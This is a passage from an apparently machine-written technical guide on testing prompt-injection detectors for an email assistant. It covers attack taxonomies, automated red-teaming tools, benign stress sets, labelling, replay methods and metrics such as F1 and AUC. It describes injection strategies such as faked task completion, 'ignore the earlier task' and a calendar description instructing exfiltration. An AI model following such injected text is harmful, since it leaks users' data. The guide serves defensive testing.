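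### A grid of goals, routes and techniques

A mix of sources can still leave large gaps. To find them, the team can sort its working attacks into a grid by the attacker's goal, the delivery route and the *technique family* (how the text tries to make the model obey).

Existing security lists help with some of this. According to Damianakis and Psounis, MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's lists and NIST's classification organise prompt injection by threat model, delivery or goal. The team can compare its own goals and routes with the OWASP or ATLAS categories to see whether it has forgotten any, and add the matching category to each record so that other security staff can find it. These lists are less useful for the technique. For that, the same researchers' PIAtlas taxonomy has six families, defined by the part of the text that the attacker changes:

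- instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself;
- structural spoofing changes where the text seems to come from;
- obfuscation changes how easily a check can read the text;
- social engineering changes the reason given for obeying;
- scenario framing changes the situation or role in which the model judges the request;
- output coercion changes the form that the reply must take.

The families divide into 34 techniques. The researchers chose six families provisionally and would add another if attacks appeared that don't fit the existing ones. They didn't need a seventh when they sorted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes.

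The email assistant's grid has 96 cells, one for each combination of four goals, four routes and six families. This invented slice covers one goal, sending the customer list to a stranger. Each number is a count of working attacks. "0 of 15" means the red team tried 15 attacks and none worked, and a dash means nobody has tried any.

| Route | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
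|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message body | 41 | 12 | 3 | 26 | 0 of 15 | 5 |
| Subject line | 6 | 0 of 10 | – | 4 | – | – |
| Attachment | 18 | 7 | – | 9 | 2 | – |
| Invitation description | – | – | – | 3 | – | – |

The slice holds 136 working attacks, but they cover only 12 of its 24 cells, and 87 of them are in message bodies. The two cells with only failed attempts are weak evidence that the model resists those combinations, and the ten cells marked with a dash provide no evidence. Five of those ten are in invitations. The red team should write its next attacks for the ten dashed cells, starting with the goals that would do the most damage.

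Filling all 96 cells may take too long. Pairwise testing, a method from software testing, covers every pair of categories rather than every combination of three. Here, 24 well-chosen attacks are enough to pair every goal with every route and every family, and every route with every family. This smaller set could miss a weakness that appears only with a particular combination of goal, route and family.

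Many attacks use more than one family. In the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the typical attack combined two families and three techniques. The team can file each attack under its main family, as in the slice above, and list the others in its record.

The grid also shows that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six families. In LLMail-Inject, a contest in which attackers faced a working email defence, people used structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering far more than the benchmarks do. A team that relied on benchmarks alone would therefore have the least data on techniques that people turn to when they face a defence.

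### PIPETTE: more attacks, weaker training

Automated tools can produce thousands of working attacks, but these may all use the same few ideas. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training an agent on such a collection. It used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which each train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when the target agent obeys. Both tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

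The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on each collection and tested both on 40 new tasks. They used three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on, two of which could rewrite the injection about 250 times per task. They reported results for the most successful of the three, which hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 per cent of the tasks and the other agent in 27.5 per cent.

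*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives these percentages as 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. The researchers repeated the comparison with another model, Llama-8B, and with another training method, in which the agent imitates correct behaviour. The table shows the number of hijacked tasks out of 40, with attacks from the researchers' own tool, PIPETTE-Red, in the last column.

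| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger PISmith collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons, but two of those gaps are only one and two tasks. The gap of eight tasks could also be due to chance. If the two agents were equally vulnerable and the results independent, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten. The experiment shows that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't show that they usually make it worse.

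He and colleagues blame repetition, at least in part. Once a tool finds a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by repeating it. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

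To compare strategies instead, the researchers had a language model explain how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers and looked for a small "dictionary" of basic strategies that could rebuild them all. With the explanations in a table *X*, the dictionary in *D* and the amounts of each strategy in *Γ*, the method minimises

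½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁.

The first part measures how badly the dictionary rebuilds the explanations. The second penalises explanations that need many strategies, and *α* sets the strength of that penalty. The researchers used a dictionary of 32 strategies. Another language model then scored from 0 to 1 how fully the dictionary explained a new attack.

They applied this score to a family of attacks that the tools had not produced. If a tool kept discovering new strategies, its dictionary should have explained these attacks increasingly well. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stopped rising early. PIPETTE-Red later reached about 0.60 and 0.77, respectively.

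PIPETTE-Red does this with an extra reward for new strategies:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explanation score),

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A working attack that the dictionary explains at 0.9 earns only 0.1, while one that it explains at 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however strange it is. The researchers rebuild the dictionary every 25 training steps and keep the old strategies in it, so the tool can't earn the full reward again by returning to an earlier trick.

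Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the fewest hijacked tasks in all four comparisons. But PIPETTE-Red also found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so the result could be due to the variety of its attacks, their quantity, or both.

The complete PIPETTE system also changes how the agent learns. The agent checks whether a tool output contains instructions and whether its next action serves the user's request. A further reward favours words that the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to follow it. In tests on three models, attacks that could rewrite themselves still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of tasks without attacks, up from 62 per cent before training. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks had cut the completion rate to 49 per cent.

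The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate risk across ordinary tasks. They had not checked the model that gave the explanation scores against human judgements. They also don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the gap.

Most importantly, the researchers hardened an agent rather than calibrating a detector. A detector trained on thousands of rewordings could plausibly develop the same blind spots, but this experiment didn't test that. The researchers also put PromptGuard, Meta's detector, in front of the untrained Qwen3-4B and tried five fixed attack templates. Three of them succeeded on less than 0.3 per cent of tasks. The other two succeeded on 20 and 31 per cent, compared with 27 and 42 per cent without the detector. A test set containing only the first three templates would have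 made PromptGuard look almost perfect.

### From a thousand attacks to a few families

A team can check for repetition in its own set by removing exact duplicates, then replacing names, addresses and amounts with placeholders so that copies of one template become identical. Copies of the same template should stay together, in either the training data or the sealed test set. The team then sorts the remaining attacks by technique family.

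Suppose a tool has produced 1,000 working attacks and the detector catches 884 of them. Sorted by family, the invented results look like this:

| Family | Attacks | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 620 | 589 | 95% |
| Instruction manipulation | 240 | 216 | 90% |
| Structural spoofing | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| Output coercion | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Obfuscation | 15 | 3 | 20% |
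| Scenario framing | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The average per attack is 884 out of 1,000, or 88.4 per cent. The average per family is

(95 + 90 + 70 + 40 + 20 + 20) / 6 ≈ 55.8 per cent.

The average per attack depends heavily on how many attacks the tool wrote in each family. If it had produced another 1,000 social-engineering attacks with the same detection rate, the average would have risen to about 92 per cent with no change to the detector. The average per family removes this effect, but it gives scenario framing, which has only five attacks, as much weight as social engineering. Real attackers won't use the families equally either, and the team rarely knows what mix to expect. The team should report both averages along with the table, and collect more attacks in the small families before relying on their rates.

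### Technique coverage and fair comparisons

AutoPI addresses the same problem by working through a fixed list of 132 entries under PIAtlas's 34 techniques. For each task, a language model writes an injection for each entry, then revises the failed ones using a judge's comments. Damianakis and Psounis measure the result by *technique coverage*, the share of the 34 techniques with at least one successful attack against a given model. A tool that succeeds on every task with the same technique has a 100% attack success rate but covers only 1 of the 34 techniques.

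On AgentDojo, AutoPI's successful attacks against the model Qwen3.6-35B used 31 techniques. PIMiner, the best of three competing tools, used 22. Climbing the Hill, a tool trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded on about twice as many tasks as AutoPI but used 21 techniques, and more than 99 per cent of its successful attacks included a claim of authority.

These totals aren't quite a fair comparison, because a tool with more successes has more chances to include a rare technique. The invented set of 1,000 attacks shows the effect. If a family has *n* of the *N* attacks, the chance that a random sample of *k* attacks includes at least one from that family is

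1 − C(*N* − *n*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of families in the sample. For 50 attacks from the set, the total is about 4.5 instead of 6. A red team that found only those 50 would seem less inventive, although its attacks came from exactly the same mix.

Damianakis and Psounis therefore also drew equal numbers of successes from each tool and averaged over many random draws. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI still led, but its advantage over PIMiner fell from nine techniques to 2.5. With only eight successes each, PIMiner led AutoPI by 14.3 to 10.1, because each of its attacks combines more techniques. The ranking can thus depend on the sample size, so a team comparing two tools should look at several sizes.

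AutoPI also has an advantage because it is scored on the same list it works from. The researchers had a language model label every tool's attacks from the text alone, and they also compared the attacks using a similarity measure that doesn't use the list. AutoPI did better on that measure for tasks that AgentDojo's standard template couldn't break, but PIMiner equalled or beat AutoPI over all tasks. AutoPI's wider coverage is therefore well supported for the harder tasks and less certain overall.

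The experiments measured attacks on models and didn't test a detector, but the researchers expect AutoPI to work on detectors too and to show which families get through. For a detector team, coverage means both how many techniques have at least one working attack in the test set and how many of each technique's attacks the detector catches. A set with one attack for each of 31 techniques is broad, but a single attack can't give a useful detection rate for its technique.

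## Building the set of ordinary inputs, and labelling both sets

An email assistant reads far more ordinary messages than attacks, so its users will notice the detector mainly through its false alarms. StackOne, a company that connects AI agents to business software, found that an early version of its detector flagged about 7 per cent of harmless records. Dingeto points out in *Detection Isn't the Hard Part* that, at that rate, an agent would lose one in every 14 employee records it requested. A test that contained only attacks would not have revealed this problem.

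### A representative set and a stress set

The team needs two separate collections of benign samples. A *representative set* is a random sample of the application's real traffic, and the share of it that the detector flags estimates the live false-positive rate. A *stress set* contains benign samples that the team chooses because they resemble attacks. It exposes the detector's weaknesses, but its false-positive rate doesn't estimate the live one, because most ordinary traffic is much easier to classify.

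The representative set should cover every entry point in its usual proportion. Unlike the attack set, it should also keep repeated texts. If an automatic delivery notice makes up 30 per cent of the mail, it should make up about 30 per cent of the sample, because a false alarm on that notice would affect 30 per cent of messages. The team should store each text exactly as the detector receives it, including any formatting and field names.

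For the stress set, the team can collect password notices, messages full of instructions to colleagues, and security newsletters that quote attacks. Software records are another good source. Dingeto's examples include the administrator's label "Delete Test Field" and the log entry "Bulk updated description". Build logs and error messages also often contain words such as "kill" and "ignore".

If the team knows how common such messages are, it can connect the two kinds of result:

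live FPR = *s* × FPR on hard messages + (1 − *s*) × FPR on the rest,

where *s* is the share of real traffic that consists of hard messages. Suppose the detector flags 30 per cent of hard messages and 0.1 per cent of the rest. If 2 per cent of the company's mail is hard, the live rate is about 0.7 per cent. At a security firm where 20 per cent of the mail is hard, the same detector would flag about 6 per cent. The formula works only if the hard samples are typical of the hard messages that the application really receives, and hand-picked samples are usually more difficult than that.

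The results should report the two rates separately, because a combined figure would depend mostly on how many hard samples the team wrote. The stress set should still be included. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that without it, a detector can look strong while blocking realistic messages.

### Privacy, and attacks hidden in the logs

Live messages make the best representative set, but they contain names, salaries and customer details. The safest option is to run the detector inside the system that already holds them and export only the scores, but then the engineers can't read the false alarms to find their cause.

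In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to turn private text into test samples that others can read. They started with web pages that a deployed browser agent had visited. A masking tool hid personal information, and a language model then replaced names, addresses and brands with fictional ones while keeping the page's layout. A second model checked that no real content remained, and people inspected about a tenth of the pages. The researchers left the injections unchanged and discarded any page that still failed after three rounds, which reduced 58,036 pages to 48,092.

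Rewriting an input can change a detector's verdict, for example by replacing an unusual product name that had caused a false alarm. A team can check for this by scoring the original and rewritten versions inside the secure system and comparing the results.

Logs that seem clean may also contain real injections. Suppose 10,000 logged emails include eight unnoticed attacks, and the detector flags six of them along with ten harmless emails. If the team treats the whole log as benign, it will calculate an FPR of 16 out of 10,000, or 0.16 per cent, when the true figure is 0.10 per cent. Better detectors are affected more, because each hidden attack they catch is counted as a false positive.

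Removing every email that the detector flags would be a worse mistake, because it would delete the false alarms along with the attacks and give the detector a perfect score. A person has to read each flagged email and decide from its content whether it is an attack. To look for attacks that the detector missed, the team can search the log with a different detector or a list of suspicious phrases and read the results.

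Such searches produce many false leads. Chen and colleagues began with about 1.1 million distinct pages that either a classifier or a set of text patterns had marked as suspicious. Three language models each judged every page twice, and the researchers labelled a page as injected only if at least four of the six votes were for that label. Only 5.3 per cent passed. The classifier had marked about 603,000 pages, so even if it had found every injected page, about nine in ten of its flags would have been false alarms by this standard.

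Models can't vote for an injection they don't recognise, so an attack set built by voting leaves out the kinds that language models find hardest to detect. Two votes from the same model are also far from independent.

### Agreeing on the labels

Labellers need a written rule before they start. Kale and Vishwanath's definition of an injection (text that asks the agent for something its user didn't request) works for most tool outputs, but labellers must still decide whom an instruction addresses. *CommandSans* (2025) describes a labelling system built on GPT-4 that marks instructions meant for the AI but not those meant for the human recipient of an email. The researchers checked 100 samples from each run by hand and found that, on average, fewer than 5 per cent were mislabelled. That error rate would still be too high for a benign set meant to measure an FPR of 1 per cent.

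Attack sets contain doubtful cases too. Contestants in *LLMail-Inject* (2025) sometimes sent the email assistant harmless text to see how its defences would respond. A language model labelled 15,873 submissions from the contest's first phase as injections, 2,500 as not injections, and 13,796 (43 per cent) as unclear.

At least two people should label the samples without seeing the detector's verdicts, and they should be able to choose "unclear". The team can then calculate each rate without the unclear samples and check how much it would change if they all belonged to one class. Suppose the detector flags 20 of 1,000 benign samples and 12 of 30 unclear ones. Its FPR is 2 per cent without the unclear samples and 3.1 per cent if all of them are benign.

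Simple agreement between labellers can be misleading when nearly all the samples belong to one class. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of samples on which two people agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

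Shire and Kim (2026) used kappa to check the labels on the hard benign samples in *PIDS-Bench*, a public test of prompt-injection detectors. Two people labelled 200 of the samples and agreed on whether a sample was benign in 199 cases. Because they called nearly all of them benign, they would have agreed on about 96.6 per cent by chance, and kappa was 0.85. They agreed on whether a sample was related to security in only 75.5 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.53. That disagreement matters little, because only the benign label affects the false-positive rate. Both labellers belonged to the project, and Shire and Kim acknowledge that an outside check is still needed.

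They also argue that any injections left among the benign samples could only raise the measured FPR. This is true if the detector flags injections more often than harmless text, as any useful detector should. But each injection the detector misses lowers the rate slightly, because it adds to the sample total without adding a false alarm.

### Clean replay and differential replay

Labelling an agent's tool outputs by hand is tedious, but a test environment can supply most of the labels. Liu used AgentDojo, which includes the correct tool calls for each of its user tasks. In a *clean replay*, Liu ran these calls without a language model in an environment free of attacks, and recorded each output exactly as an agent would receive it. The outputs are benign because the environment contains no injection that a tool could return. The 97 tasks produced 339 outputs.

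Liu added the attacks through a *differential replay*, which meant inserting an injection at every point in the environment where AgentDojo allows one, repeating the same calls and comparing each new output with the clean one. Liu labelled an output as injected if it had changed and as benign otherwise.

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to find Thursday's supplier meeting and write to the supplier to confirm the time. The task needs three calls. For the second replay, the red team adds an instruction to the meeting's description, telling the assistant to send the user's calendar to an outside address.

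| Tool call | Output of the clean replay | Output with the attack in place | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| List Thursday's events | Supplier meeting at 10:00, with a note about the agenda | The same meeting and note, followed by the attacker's instruction | Injected |
| Look up the supplier's address | The address | No change | Benign |
| Send the confirmation | "Message sent" | No change | Benign |

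Searching each output for the attacker's sentence can miss it, because the calendar tool may break a long description into several lines, indent them or add extra characters around quotation marks. Comparing the two replays still shows a change in these cases.

Liu's first attempt failed in this way. AgentDojo formats its outputs as YAML, a text format that wraps long passages. A search for the original text therefore missed every output that carried one particular attack template, and these outputs were all labelled benign. The final data has 585 benign outputs and 144 injected outputs for each of three templates. Labelling one template's 144 outputs benign would give even a perfect detector an apparent FPR of 144 out of 729, or about 20 per cent.

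Differential replay can also mislabel outputs. If the third call in the example returned a message number or the time of day, its output would change between runs and the team would label a harmless confirmation as injected. To prevent this, the team should reset the environment and fix its clock before each replay. The calendar might also cut off the description before the instruction begins, leaving an output that has changed but contains no attack. A person should therefore check the differences, which takes much less time than reading every output in full.

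The method needs known correct calls. AgentDojo supplies them, but a team testing its own application has to write them or record them from a successful session. The method also needs an environment free of injections, so the team can't use a copy of a live mailbox unless someone has checked it. Because the calls follow a tidy path through invented data, their outputs can't replace a representative set. A sample of ordinary prose can't either, since Liu found that detectors' false-alarm rates on prose didn't predict their rates on tool outputs.

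### Benign copies of attacked texts

Even correct labels can give a misleading result if the benign and injected samples differ in some other way. Kale and Vishwanath demonstrated this with a classifier that received only seven numbers, four about the position in the conversation and three about the length of the prompt and tool outputs, with no text or data from inside the model. On a standard test for probes, it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen benign sample 96 to 98 per cent of the time, almost as often as real probes did. The attacks in that test tended to arrive at predictable moments and to make the tool output longer.

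To remove these clues, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with three harmless samples from the same moment of the same task. A *clean twin* is the same conversation without the injection. A *look-alike* puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and the third sample contains a harmless instruction to a human reader. They then trained the same kind of probe with and without clean twins, look-alikes and some plain-text attacks among its examples. The table gives the median, across six models, of the share of harmless samples that the probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5 in applications it had trained on.

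| Harmless sample | Standard training data | With the matched samples added |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 95% | 11% |
| Instruction to a human reader | 81% | 33% |

The new training data didn't reduce detection at a threshold set on normal traffic. The probe flagged 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91 per cent before. It improved least on instructions to human readers, the only kind of harmless sample missing from its training data.

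Teams can also make a benign copy by removing the attack from an existing sample. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes using GPT-4o-mini to delete the injected part of each LLMail-Inject email and return only the legitimate text. This is quick, but the label is correct only if the model removes the whole injection. Some of these emails contain little besides the injection, and the model was allowed to return fragments or nothing, so a detector could tell the benign copies from the attacks by length. Replay avoids both problems because it starts with a complete, clean text and adds the attack.

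Chen and colleagues did the same with web pages. They inserted each real injection into a rewritten page and kept a copy without it. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models they tried as detectors, but it flagged 14 to 15 per cent of the clean copies, depending on the page's format. Two small detectors that the researchers trained on such pairs did better, and the one for text flagged 1.4 to 7.4 per cent, though both had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection.

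### Trigger words and NotInject

*Over-defence* is a false alarm that occurs because a harmless text resembles an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a person asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code. The detector ProtectAI v2 focused on the word "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

To measure this, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts containing trigger words, which are words typical of attacks. To find these words, they ranked the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts by frequency, and picked out those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 texts with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers reviewed all the texts by hand.

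Meta's first PromptGuard flagged all but three of these texts, letting through less than 1 per cent. ProtectAI v2 let through 57 per cent. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, let through 99.7 per cent but caught only 28 per cent of attacks in a separate test. A detector that flags almost nothing will do well on NotInject, so a good result there means little on its own.

To reduce the problem, Li and Liu fed their own detector every item in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as an attack. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using those words, and retrained the detector with them. The share of NotInject texts that it let through rose from 64 to 87 per cent, and the share of attacks that it detected rose from 76 to 77 per cent.

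Newer models raise far fewer false alarms on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flags none of the texts with one or two trigger words and 2.7 per cent of those with three. Granite, the worst of the classifiers compared there, flags 1.8 per cent of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6 per cent of those with three. But the texts are short, a language model wrote them around a word list, and they have been public since 2024. Li and Liu themselves expected them to underestimate false alarms in specialised fields such as medicine and finance.

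### PIDS-Bench: the test and its main result

Shire and Kim wanted to know whether detectors also over-react to harmless prompts that weren't written as tests. PIDS-Bench has a main collection of 35,000 prompts (27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing) and five stress sets.

| Stress set | Samples | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hard benign | 1,472 | Harmless prompts that resemble attacks |
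| Obfuscated attacks | 405 | Attacks with altered or invisible characters |
| Balanced subtypes | 2,297 | Six types of attack in similar numbers, plus benign prompts |
| Domain shift | 2,000 | Benign texts and attacks from medicine, law, finance and programming |
| Structural shift | 1,998 | Attacks and hard benign prompts in three new formats |

The hard benign set contains 872 *external* prompts and 600 *curated* ones. Shire and Kim took the external prompts from three public collections, choosing them by topic, such as security or system prompts, without looking at how any detector classified them. The curated prompts were written for the benchmark and fall into eight groups, including security education, fiction and technical documentation.

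Shire and Kim tested seven detectors. Three were trained on the benchmark's own data: a simple statistical model that weighs words and word pairs (TF-IDF), and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The other four were ready-made products. ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI are prompt-injection detectors, while Shire and Kim class Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 as broader safety models.

Their main measure of overall performance is *F1*, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that really contain an injection) with recall (the detection rate):

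F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the earlier invented test, the detector caught 160 of 200 attacks and raised 20 false alarms. Its precision is 0.89 (160 of 180 alarms), its recall is 0.80 (160 of 200 attacks), and its F1 is 0.84. A perfect detector would have an F1 of 1.

F1 depends heavily on the proportion of test samples that are attacks. DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.988 on PIDS-Bench, where more than half of the test samples are attacks. Shire and Kim calculate that if only one input in a thousand were an attack, the same detector's precision would fall to 0.07. Its F1 would then be about 0.13.

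These results use a threshold of 0.5, or the product's own setting if it returns only a verdict. Figures for DistilBERT and DeBERTa are averages over five training runs.

| Detector | F1 on the main test | External hard benign prompts flagged | Curated hard benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
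| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

DeBERTa had the highest F1 and flagged only 1.2 per cent of the ordinary benign prompts in the main test, but it flagged nearly a third of the hard benign prompts in the external set. The three trained detectors were tested on data similar to their training data, so their F1 scores can't be fairly compared with those of the ready-made products.

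Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes the over-defence, because their three trained detectors flagged more hard benign prompts than the broader safety models did. The table only partly supports this, since ProtectAI was also trained on injections but flagged fewer external prompts than either safety model.

### Why a new threshold or more training didn't fix it

In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32 per cent of the hard benign prompts a score of at least 0.9, so raising the threshold slightly above 0.5 would not remove those false alarms. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps for the three trained detectors, looking for one with an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10 per cent on the external prompts. No threshold met both conditions in any run. Among the thresholds that met the F1 condition, the lowest average FPR was 22.6 per cent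 for DeBERTa, 24.1 per cent for TF-IDF and 27.7 per cent for DistilBERT.

They also rescaled the scores to match real probabilities more closely, but the detectors still flagged the same prompts at 0.5.

The next attempt was to retrain the two language models with 419 additional curated hard benign prompts (called *hard negatives* in training), none of which appeared in the test.

| Detector | Curated prompts flagged, before and after | External prompts flagged, before and after |
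|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The extra training almost eliminated false alarms on the curated prompts but had no clear effect on DeBERTa's false alarms on the external prompts. DistilBERT's improvement on the external prompts varied so much between training runs that it could be due to chance. Adding 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference. Testing only on curated prompts would have made the problem look solved.

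Wording explains part of the gap. DeBERTa flagged 59 per cent of external prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a character, and 25 per cent of the others. A prompt's source also mattered, but less. Shire and Kim didn't test hard negatives from the same sources as the external prompts, so their results don't show whether those would work.

StackOne's experience suggests that they might. Whenever the company found a new kind of false alarm in production, it collected similar harmless records and retrained its detector. According to Dingeto, this cut the FPR on 940 records from about 7 to 1.7 per cent. A filter that skips fields such as dates and ID numbers then reduced it to 0.2 per cent, or about two records. These are the company's own figures, and Dingeto doesn't say whether the 940 records were separate from the training data. A team that tries this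 should seal at least one whole source of hard benign samples, as it does with attack techniques.

### Code, legal text and the limits of PIDS-Bench

DistilBERT made opposite errors on code and legal text. It caught only 43.5 per cent of attacks that used programming vocabulary and flagged 2.9 per cent of harmless code. On legal texts it caught 99.2 per cent of attacks but flagged 25.4 per cent of harmless passages from European Court of Human Rights cases. The 25.4 per cent figure varied widely between training runs, so it is only a rough estimate. TF-IDF caught 91.6 per cent of the programming attacks and flagged 25.2 per cent of the harmless legal passages. An average over all four fields would hide DistilBERT's missed attacks in code and both detectors' false alarms on legal text.

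Changing the format caused even more false alarms. Shire and Kim put hard benign prompts inside JSON (a common data format), surrounded them with other text or added an opening that resembled a system instruction, and DeBERTa flagged 81 per cent of the altered prompts. The rate was highest, at 92 per cent, for prompts with the added opening. However, that opening could have changed the meaning of some prompts, and nobody outside the construction process checked whether they were still benign.

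DeBERTa caught about 99 per cent of the obfuscated attacks and at least 95.8 per cent of each of the six attack types. The 99 per cent figure is less impressive because the training data contained the same kinds of altered characters. GPT-4o-mini also wrote many of the examples for two of the six types, so attacks from other sources may be harder to catch.

PIDS-Bench contains only English prompts, and each one stands alone, so it can't test an attack that builds up over a conversation. Its attacks don't change in response to the detector. Most of its benign text comes from collections of chatbot prompts, which differ from calendar records and email threads. Shire and Kim present their hard benign rates as a measure of sensitivity, not a forecast of live false alarms. To forecast those, a team needs a representative sample of its own traffic.

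## Turning scores into a threshold and error rates

A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold.

Suppose a detector gives four injected samples the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and five benign samples the scores 0.80, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.90, it catches two of the four injections without a false alarm. At 0.70, it catches three and flags one benign sample. At 0.40, it catches all four, still with one false alarm. The curve therefore passes through 50 per cent detection at an FPR of 0 per cent, then 75 and 100 per cent detection at an FPR of 20 per cent.

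### What the area under the curve leaves out

The *area under the curve* (AUC) reduces the curve to one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen injected sample scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. The example has 20 such pairs, and the injected sample scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.90. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

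AUC is also the average detection rate over all FPRs from 0 to 100 per cent. Nobody would run a detector that flags 60 per cent of ordinary mail, but AUC gives that FPR as much weight as any other. FPRs below 1 per cent make up only a hundredth of the curve's width, so a detector that caught nothing there could still have an AUC of 0.99.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a page in the documentation for its Guardrails toolkit, gives a similar example. The tool asks a language model whether an agent's tool call, or the data a tool returned, fits the user's request, and uses the model's confidence that it doesn't fit as the score. OpenAI tested six models on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned step. The results for three of them are enough to show the problem.

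| Judge | AUC | Detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 99.8% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (the default) | 0.993 | 98.6% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.943 | 0.0% |

OpenAI doesn't explain the zero, but its other figures suggest a cause. When gpt-4.1-nano caught 80 per cent of the misaligned conversations, or 400 of them, its precision was 0.982, which means about seven false alarms. A one per cent limit allows only five false alarms among the 500 benign conversations, and at that limit the model apparently catches nothing. That would happen if it gave the same top score to about seven benign conversations and most of the misaligned ones, because no threshold can separate conversations with equal scores.

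The steps OpenAI counts as misaligned include calls unrelated to the request, such as looking up bank accounts while scheduling a meeting, whether or not injected text caused them. The figures are therefore better evidence about AUC than about prompt injection.

AUC can also rank two detectors in the wrong order. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) compared two generations of Meta's Prompt Guard on a private collection of jailbreaks. The older model had the higher AUC, 0.987 against 0.980, but at 1 per cent FPR it caught 21.2 per cent of the attacks, while the newer 86M model caught 97.5 per cent.

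In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found a similar reversal on injections mixed with the trigger-word texts of NotInject. A simple word-counting model had an AUC of 0.92 and caught 23 per cent of attacks at 1 per cent FPR, while a DeBERTa model had a lower AUC of 0.88 but caught 35 per cent. This evidence is weaker because DeBERTa's detection rate had a standard deviation of 19 points over only three training runs.

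### PromptShield: detection at very low false-positive rates

Jacob and colleagues designed PromptShield, a benchmark and detector, for low false-positive rates. The benchmark has two kinds of traffic. Chat data is all benign and consists of requests that people typed to chatbots, plus similar stand-alone instructions. Application data joins a developer's prompt to a separate input and includes all the injections.

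Most of the injections follow four simple templates. An attack may just add a new task, tell the model to ignore the earlier one, pretend that the earlier task is finished, or combine these tricks. The training and test sets draw on different source datasets and introduce the injected task with different phrases, but the four templates appear in both sets, so the test doesn't show how the detector handles unfamiliar techniques.

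The main PromptShield detector is a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on 20,000 samples, about half of them injected. The paper gives this model's detection rate at four false positive rates, measured on about 24,000 other samples. It gives the same figures for earlier detectors and for a smaller PromptShield model based on DeBERTa.
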